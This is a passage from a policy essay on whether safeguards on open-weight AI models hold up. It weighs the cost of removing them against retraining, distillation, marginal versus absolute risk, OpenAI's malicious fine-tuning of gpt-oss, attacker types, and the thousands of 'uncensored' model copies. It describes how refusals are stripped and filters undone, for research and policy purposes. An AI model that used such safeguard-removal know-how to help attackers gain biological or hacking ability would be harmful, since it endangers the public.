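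Removing a safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch only if the safeguard made everything else the model knows useless for learning the blocked subject. Henderson and colleagues achieved this with a tiny model and a single narrow task. It looks much harder for a general assistant. Reading a virology paper takes the same vocabulary, chemistry and reasoning as reading a paper on vaccines, so a developer who disabled those would be left with a model that could do little.

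The gap can also shrink when an attacker wants only one narrow ability, because a smaller, specialised model may be enough. T should then be the cost of training that smaller model, which could be a small fraction of what the developer spent.

### Distillation

Distillation is a middle route between fine-tuning and training from scratch, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Those outputs are more useful for training than ordinary web text, so the student needs less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the computing used to train the teacher.

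Savings on modern models are harder to estimate. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow ones. Small student models lose a good deal of ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while students distilled from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but less well elsewhere, particularly on tasks that depend on recalling many facts, a weakness that would matter in virology.

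R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them would cost about $2,400, at $2.74 an hour and a quarter of peak speed. But the student in these experiments was Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already pretrained at great expense, so somebody building a student from scratch would have to pay for pretraining as well. If they already have a capable student without the safeguard, they have a substitute and don't need to retrain anything.

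Distillation also can't transfer what the teacher model doesn't produce. A teacher that refuses questions about pathogens gives the student only refusals to learn from on that subject, and one that never learned the subject can provide little useful training data. An attacker can therefore use a safeguarded teacher to get general competence cheaply, but still has to find the dangerous knowledge elsewhere, just as if they had fine-tuned the original model.

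Companies already use the method on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A closed developer can watch for such campaigns or limit its best model to selected customers. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because anyone can run the model on their own machines and generate as many outputs as they like.

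### How fast is the cost falling?

A given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach as chips deliver more computing per dollar and as better methods and data reduce the computing needed. The essay on biological risk that compared tamper resistance to a clock's gears uses Epoch AI's figures for both. Computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and the computing needed falls about threefold, so the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year.

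Recent chip rental prices have not followed the projected fall in hardware costs. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes reported a transaction price of $2.74 by October 2026. These are different kinds of contract, so the comparison is loose, but renting chips for the run that O'Brien and colleagues did would have cost about $27,000 at the October 2025 price and $43,000 at the October 2026 price. That cost limits how much protection their safeguard can give, and it rose by more than half in a year when the projection has it falling.

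The 1.4-fold rate may still hold over a longer period, because it describes how much computing a dollar buys, and newer chips can offer more computing per dollar even while rents on older ones rise. The shortage also seems to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Changes in rental prices affect both fine-tuning and retraining, so they change the ceiling in dollars without much changing how it compares with the removal cost.

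The rate at which methods improve is much less certain. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3. Other estimates seem to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this one alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

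The agreement is weaker than it looks, however, because *The Price of Progress* measured the falling cost of using models, not of training them. It started from the prices people pay and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. A method that makes a finished model cheaper to run does not necessarily make a new one cheaper to train.

Most newer estimates of how fast training efficiency is improving are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was about tenfold a year, including training done after pretraining, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a higher figure by measuring how quickly the minimum computing needed for each level of ability has fallen. A commenter on the post thought 60-fold was too high and threefold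 too low.

MIRI's question is close to the one that matters here, since an attacker who retrains is trying to match an existing model and can use every method published since, including distillation. But the estimate depends on test scores, and developers can train small models to do well on tests. If a cheap new model matches an old one on a benchmark but is worse at long, unfamiliar tasks, the cost of truly replacing the old model has fallen by less than estimated.

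An attacker would probably benefit less than these averages imply, for two more reasons. First, Epoch AI argues that much of the progress comes from better data, and companies spend billions on data for the tasks their customers want. They have little reason to produce it for the rarer parts of virology. Second, some improvements in method help mainly in large training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. Someone training a small model would therefore benefit less than a big company.

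Overall, a 4.2-fold decline per year looks like a reasonable middle estimate. The essay calls this rate aggressive, but the newer evidence makes a faster decline in the cost of general ability at least as likely as a slower one.

### The projection for Evo 2

The essay applies its rates to Evo 2, the open-weight DNA model, which it estimates cost about $10 million to train. If the cost falls by a constant factor r each year, the time until it reaches some target is

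years = ln($10 million ÷ target) ÷ ln(r)

The essay says that at the combined rate, the cost would fall below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six, but the formula gives 3.2 and 4.8 years. The table adds two rates that combine the 1.4-fold improvement in chips with Epoch AI's newer figures for methods. One uses the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the other uses its best guess.

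| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 | Years to $10,000 | Removal cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (chips only) | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 | $27,000 |
| 2.8-fold (methods at twofold) | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | $220,000 |
| 4.2-fold (methods at threefold) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | $741,000 |
| 14-fold (methods at tenfold) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | $27 million |

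The last column shows how much a safeguard must cost to remove today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for the next three years. This is $10,000 × r³, or about $27,000 if costs fall 1.4-fold a year and about $741,000 if they fall 4.2-fold. The longest attack on the filtered language models cost $123, so these targets are about 220 and 6,000 times what anyone has shown a filter to withstand.

No safeguard can meet some of the targets. If costs fell 14-fold a year, the developer would need a removal cost of $27 million on a model that somebody else could train for $10 million. The small filtered model fails sooner because its ceiling is $43,000. Even a perfect safeguard on it would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for about four years if only chips improved, and for about one year at the combined rate.

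The cost of removing a safeguard may fall more slowly than the cost of retraining, although the essay assumes that both fall at the same rate. Much of the progress in training methods comes from better architectures, which don't help somebody who fine-tunes Evo 2 because its architecture is already fixed. They benefit only from cheaper chips and better fine-tuning techniques. If their costs fell only 1.4-fold a year, a safeguard that costs $27,000 to remove today would still cost $10,000 to remove in three years. Training a replacement for Evo 2 would by then cost about $135,000 at the combined rate, so retraining would still be more expensive than removal. For removal to cost $10,000 in three years, it probably needs to cost between $27,000 and $741,000 today, but nobody has measured how quickly the cost of removal falls for a model that has already been released.

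The rates for methods also come from models trained on text. Whether they apply to models trained on DNA is a guess.

### What larger models would need

The models whose safeguards researchers have attacked are mostly small, and the ones that matter most may be a hundred or a thousand times larger. To extend its estimate to them, the essay assumes that removal cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

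C₀ is the cost of removing the safeguards from a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for a model with N parameters, and k determines how quickly the cost grows with size. A model ten times larger costs the same to attack if k is 0, ten times as much if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

k can be expected to be near 1, because the computing needed per token is proportional to the number of parameters. If the attacker needs the same amount of text whatever the model's size, the cost grows in proportion to size. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would push k below 1. For retraining, k is about 2, because developers who train efficiently also give larger models more text. Rathi and Radford found that undoing a filter takes a smaller share of pretraining as models grow, which implies that k is below 2 but doesn't show whether it is above 1.

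The next table gives the k a safeguard would need to keep its removal cost above $10,000 for three years. The essay uses a model with 7 billion parameters and three values for C₀. The lowest, $200, is the essay's own rounder estimate of what the attack on the filtered models cost. In each cell, the first number assumes that costs fall 1.4-fold a year, and the second assumes 4.2-fold.

| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
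|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 / 3.6 | 1.1 / 1.8 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 0.7 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.6 |

For a 70-billion-parameter model, somewhat larger than Evo 2, the difficulty of undoing today's filtering would have to grow much faster than the model's size. k also can't stay above 2 for long, because removing the filtering would eventually cost more than retraining the model.

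Safeguards look more promising on the largest models. If k is 1, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove at 7 billion parameters would cost $200,000 to remove at 7 trillion, which is well above the $27,000 that the slow rate requires but still below $741,000. The essay concludes that developers should concentrate on safeguarding large models if resistance scales well with size. That seems right, especially since large models also have far higher ceilings. But a power law fitted to one point at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. The $200 is also the cost of a failed attack, so the true C₀ could be higher.

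### Does a cheap old ability stay dangerous?

The projection tracks the cost of one fixed level of ability, but developers keep building more capable and more expensive models. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, so the ceiling on how much protection a new model's safeguard can offer at release has been rising. At the combined rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost less than $1 million in about 4.3 years and less than $10,000 in 7.5 years. Falling costs are therefore a much more urgent problem for safeguards on small models than for those on frontier models.

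Those years only matter if the old ability becomes harmless in the meantime, which depends on the subject. A model that can find the flaws in 2026 software is less useful to an attacker once people have used equal or better models to find and fix them. Cybersecurity defenders can fix flaws almost as fast as models improve, at least where somebody maintains the software. If an attacker gets a 2026 hacking model in 2030, most of its attacks may no longer work.

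In biology, the abilities of older models are likely to stay dangerous for longer. A virus that could spread through an unprotected population in 2026 would probably still be a threat in 2030 unless someone had developed a vaccine or made the necessary materials harder to buy. If a model is capable enough to help a novice build such a virus, it will remain so however capable newer models become. Epoch AI warns that soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves. If costs fall tenfold a year, its best guess, the cost of training a $500 million model would take about 2.7 years to fall to $1 million, which is still more than most novices have.

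Long before then, an attacker may be able to download a model that does what they want. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of ability. At the combined rate, the cost of training a replacement falls by less than 40 percent in four months. As long as other developers release comparable models without the safeguard, those releases will make the safeguard less useful years before cheaper training does.

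## Does a safeguard matter when other open models lack it?

A safeguard does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally useful model without it. That was roughly the situation in biology when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, because other open-weight models scored nearly as well. A safeguard can still matter if its model is clearly better or easier to run than the alternatives, or if other developers adopt similar safeguards.

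### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds, because researchers kept talking past each other. Some had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. The proposed method has six steps:

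1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but they don't conclude that the six were wrong.

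They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They made this judgment in February 2024, well before an open-weight model could build exploits on its own, as GLM-5.3 now can. They judged the risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use that model with far less skill than Photoshop requires.

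Comparing removal, retraining and substitutes covers only what an attacker must spend to get a model's help. Kapoor and colleagues also consider what happens once the attacker has that help. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages for free may do little extra harm. But defenders can't always keep up. Kapoor and colleagues mention that synthetic child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police.

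The image example also shows that the risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Open image models added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but one more adds very little compared with those people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues accept that people would keep misusing the old models even if every future one had robust safeguards. Many of the old ones run on a phone. Premise 3 of the objection, that an attacker can use another model, is about as strong here as it could be.

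The US government considered marginal risk soon afterwards. President Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to report on open-weight models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The NTIA compared open-weight models with closed models and with other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify immediate restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. Much of that evidence has to come from the developer when a model is still unreleased.

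### What OpenAI did to its own model

OpenAI produced such evidence for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that counting a released model's refusals is a poor way to measure the harm it could do, since attackers can change the model. Before the release, they therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

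Their imagined attacker is technically skilled, can gather data on the dangerous subject and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption is weaker than it seems. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $5.8 million at the October 2026 rental price. An attacker with a budget in the high seven figures could afford that, so the main obstacle would have to be a lack of expertise.

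The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model for the kind of answer the trainer wants. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to browse the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. Early tests had shown it was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

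They then compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on four biology tests.

| Test | Human experts | Compared with experts | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Below o3; about level with all three open models |
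| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the group's consensus | Between the two | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Worse | Below o3; clearly above the open models |

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

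The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a vulnerable program and retrieving a hidden string. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They attribute most of its failures to general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

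### How the results supported release

OpenAI compared these results with a fixed threshold and with existing open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also reported that on most biology tests, at least one of the existing models, without any malicious fine-tuning, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and said their findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

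Outside reviewers checked OpenAI's method but not its decision to release the weights. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 marked most urgent. One reviewer, the AI evaluation organization METR, states that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights (METR, 2025).

The comparison was uneven, mostly in a way that made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, and in the company's own tests the rivals had no browser. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to the existing risk.

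However, test scores also omit how easily people can run or fine-tune a model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in this. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. A bigger model with the same score is no help to someone who can't run it.

The study also contains a discouraging result on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text in several biology datasets. The researchers expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. But after they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

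This is weak evidence against thorough filtering. Half of a very large collection of biology texts is still a lot of biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their strong filter flagged. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they didn't try putting the filtered documents back. They list this omission among the ways their attack may have fallen short of the worst case.

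So premise 3 was largely true of gpt-oss in biology. Its filter had no visible effect on its scores, and anyone put off by its refusals could have used a rival model of similar ability. But by OpenAI's measure, none of the open-weight models it tested was yet good enough to give novices serious help, so the danger from the available substitutes was fairly modest.

### Few later releases have been through the same test

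Other developers have rarely published anything comparable. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and examined 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

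Developers have shown more interest in releasing models in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered it through its own service and later published the weights. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The framework recommends malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release, but its account of the GLM-5.3 release doesn't mention that step.

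*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American company Thinking Machines, also argues for staged release. The company's assessment of its Inkling models started from the fact that more capable models were available. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on what other companies have released.

### How small additions become a large one

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the study, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Although gpt-oss had not become any safer, OpenAI added both models to the comparison and concluded that they had advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly extend what open models could do.

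*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two ways of choosing a baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

In an invented example, novices without AI score 35 percent on a biology test and experts score 60 percent. Developers release ten open-weight models, one every two months. The first scores 38 percent, and each later model scores three points more than the one before. A moving rule lets developers release a model that scores up to four points above the best open-weight model so far, or above the novices if there isn't one yet. A fixed rule lets them release a model that scores up to 15 points above the novices.

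| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over novices | Moving rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38% | 3 | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5th | 50% | 3 | 15 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6th | 53% | 3 | 18 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 9th | 62% | 3 | 27 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 10th | 65% | 3 | 30 | Allowed | Blocked |

The moving rule never blocks a release. A year and a half after the first release, anyone can download a model that beats the experts, even though no developer has added more than three points. Random error makes the problem worse because some tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly report that a three-point gain was too small to detect.

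Danger can also rise suddenly while scores rise steadily. If a novice needs expert-level help to succeed, the ninth release causes most of the harm because it is the first to score above 60 percent. A developer who looked only at its gain over the eighth release would see the same three points as before.

### Published objections to marginal risk

Several papers warn against this kind of drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to boiling a frog, because the overall risk rises without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the concern that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. Wallace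 and colleagues at OpenAI recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, so that a series of releases doesn't reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

Developers can also choose the baseline that suits them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed companies' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they used a pre-AI or post-AI baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is often unclear whether a company should count its own existing models or only its competitors'. A company that counts its own can release a risky model and then include it in the baseline when assessing the next one.

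The same paper warns that if baselines include models competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company that behaves recklessly also gives its rivals evidence for the same argument.

Waiting has a similar effect. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today "can become less risky as the ecosystem changes". The world may really have become safer, because hospitals have stocked vaccines or software companies have fixed flaws in their products, or a rival may have released something just as dangerous. The model might pass a marginal test in either case, so a developer that delays a release should say which one happened.

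### What defenders of marginal risk can reply

Defenders can point out that a developer controls only its own releases. Suppose the fixed rule blocks the sixth model in the example, but other companies ignore the rule and release models that score 65 percent. Withholding a model that scores 53 percent then protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost when a model isn't released, so it can't settle a release decision by itself. But any sensible decision has to consider what difference the release would make.

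*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also defends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It argues that the increase must be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. Using absolute terms avoids a common mistake, but it doesn't prevent drift, since ten small absolute increases also add up.

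The argument about control depends on other developers doing the same whatever this one did. That is doubtful, because each release gives competitors weights to build on, outputs to train on and a higher baseline to cite. A full marginal assessment would count these effects as part of the difference a release makes, but the comparison of test scores for gpt-oss left them out.

Another reply is to combine a marginal test with an absolute limit, as OpenAI did. The two tests gave the same answer in August 2025, but they may soon give different answers, if they don't now. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as "High" in biology. On Raschka's general index, the best open-weight model in December 2026 matches a closed model from about three months earlier. A general index is poor evidence about biology, but some open-weight models have probably passed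 the level at which OpenAI became cautious.

Once that has happened, a new model of the same ability would fail the absolute test but pass the marginal one. A developer who wants to pass both tests can build a model that is bad at the dangerous subject, for example by thoroughly filtering its training data. The model could then pass the absolute test regardless of what others have released, provided testers try and fail to restore the ability.

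Tse and colleagues take a middle position between judging models by marginal risk and by absolute risk. They would test a model most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models and more lightly if it falls well below them. They also want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release. Their threshold depends partly on how much risk a society can absorb, so stricter checks on DNA orders could make a given model acceptable. This is more useful than considering only one kind of risk, but the framework leaves the final decision to the developer's judgement, and developers usually want to release their models.

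### Which open models lead, and what protects them

Premise 3 also depends on which models an attacker can download. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they have been catching up with closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

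AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, the model was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but well behind the leading American models. One test measured how far a model got towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or assisting with offensive operations. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led Raschka's general index in December.

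| Open-weight model | Developer | Ability | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | Close to the best open models in biology in August 2025 | Filtered data and refusal training; malicious fine-tuning before release |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Four to seven months behind closed models at hacking | CAISI found it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese models, but users who host it can remove the protection |
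| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Four to seven months behind closed models at hacking | Easy to bypass, according to The Decoder |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | Best open model at hacking when tested | Did not block offensive hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Can build exploits on its own | Staged release, but no meaningful safeguards in the model, according to Fasano and colleagues |

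A staged release can't replace a weight-level safeguard. The early stages of GLM-5.3's release gave Z.ai's security partners time to study the model, but didn't make misuse harder once the company had published the weights.

For hacking, then, an American developer who adds a strong safeguard to a model no better than Kimi K3 can't expect it to stop many attackers. There is much less evidence on biology. The recent government results in the table cover hacking and jailbreaks, not how well Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would help someone grow a virus. A developer who says a biology safeguard is pointless because rival models lack one should have to show that those models are good at biology.

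### When one developer's safeguard still matters

A safeguard matters most on the most capable open-weight model, because an attacker who can't use that model has to settle for a weaker one. In the invented example, suppose the fifth developer builds a safeguard that keeps its model's biology score at 38 percent whatever attackers do to it. Attackers would then use the fourth model, which scores 47 percent, instead of the 50 percent the fifth would have scored without the safeguard. Two months later, they could switch to the sixth model, which scores 53 percent and has no safeguard. If all ten developers had built the same safeguard, no open-weight model would have scored above 38 percent.

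The real gaps are also fairly short. On Raschka's index, Amazon Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who lost access to Kimi could switch to Ergo and lose at most 84 days of progress in general ability. The loss could be larger in a subject where one model is unusually strong, or smaller if someone can jailbreak a closed model that is better than either. Wallace and colleagues allowed for jailbreaking by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

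Substitutes may also be harder to run. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among people with resources. Someone with an ordinary computer may be able to run a small model but not a much larger one that is equally capable. They could rent access to the larger model from a hosting company, but the company could keep records and close their account. A safeguard on a good small model could therefore stop some people even when a larger, unprotected model exists. Copies of the small model with the safeguard removed would weaken this effect.

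The largest benefit of a safeguard could come from persuading or obliging other developers to follow. A developer that adds one can show that protection takes few extra resources, which makes it harder for the next developer to refuse, though it can't remove the substitutes already in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. A legal standard would go further because it would also apply to competitors, leaving attackers fewer new models to switch to.

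So far the norm is weak. In their framework, Tse and colleagues describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences available. A leading Chinese developer helped write the framework, which is encouraging, but it appeared in November 2026, after GLM-5.3, and nothing obliges Z.ai to follow it. In the United States, Tech Policy Press reports that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, both American and Chinese. A developer who builds a good safeguard therefore bears the burden alone, while competitors can release unprotected models without any official test of what attackers could do with them.

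## Who is stopped by a barrier that an expert can cross?

A barrier that an expert can cross may still stop people with less skill, money or patience. Refusal training rarely stops them for long, because experts publish altered copies of the model that anyone can download. Filtering the training data could stop more people in a field such as virology, where few hobbyists could restore the missing knowledge or tell whether they had succeeded.

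### Five kinds of attacker

How much a safeguard matters depends first on who is trying to get past it. The table assumes that nobody has yet published an altered copy of the model.

| Attacker | Remove the safeguard | Train a new model | Use a substitute | What a safeguard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Only with a ready-made tool | No | Yes, if it is easy to install | May stop them altogether |
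| Petty criminal | Refusals, with a tool or a guide | No | Yes, often as a paid service | Makes the help dearer or worse |
| Skilled individual | Refusals easily; missing knowledge only with the right data | A small one | Yes | Delays them, mainly outside their own field |
| Organised group | Yes, if it can hire the right people | A strong one, if it is very rich | Yes | Adds expense, staff and risk of discovery |
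| State | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |

Casual users want quick results, and most can't fine-tune a model. They are unlikely to make much progress with a virology protocol, but they can do real damage with an image generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a finding that 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

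A petty criminal can buy a finished service without modifying a model's weights. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found sellers on underground forums advertising chatbots that write malicious code. The seller removes the safeguard once, or picks a model that never had one, and spreads the expense over all the customers. WormGPT, one of the best-known services, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open model that had no refusal training.

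A skilled individual can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, and might be able to afford the roughly $43,000 it costs to train a small model. But getting past data filtering takes skill in both fine-tuning and virology, and someone who has one may lack the other. Filtering should therefore stop more people than refusal training does.

Organised groups can hire people for both, though each recruit is another person who might reveal the plan. Such groups may also prefer simpler technology. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A filtered model that an amateur has retrained on virology papers is not obviously reliable, so a group that could get past the filter might still choose not to.

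### One person can remove it for everyone

Once one person removes the safeguard, or trains a comparable model without it, and uploads the result, everyone else only has to download a file. A safeguard that cost $10,000 to remove then protects no better than one that cost $10. If this is right, the skill and budget of the typical attacker hardly matter, because the safeguard has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

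Suppose n people are able to remove a safeguard, and each has an independent chance q of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1,000 people can remove the safeguards and each has a 1 percent chance (q) of publishing a copy without them, it is practically certain that someone will. With 500 people the chance is still above 99 percent, with 100 it is 63 percent, and with 20 it is 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why making removal modestly harder could easily achieve nothing. The number of people who can do it has to fall to around 1/q, here 100, before the chance drops much.

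Film and software companies have long had the same problem. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that broke the encryption on DVDs and let people copy a film without understanding how the encryption worked. The copy protection on computer games usually gets broken too. Publishers keep paying for it because a large share of a game's sales comes in the first weeks, so even a short delay is worth money.

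The comparison with piracy fits refusal training well, because an altered model, like a pirated film, is complete and the user can see at once that it works. It fits filtered models less well, because somebody has to supply the missing knowledge before anyone can share it. Delaying piracy helps a game's seller because buyers lose interest in old games, but delaying access to help with a pathogen reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

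### Counting the altered copies

Altered copies are plentiful. Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. The most detailed survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers uploads to the site from January 2024 to early March 2026. Counts of these models differ partly because they include different things.

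| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Casper, 2025 | About 7,000 | Search results for "uncensored" or "abliterated" |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with one of three tags |
| Lin and colleagues, to March 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets |

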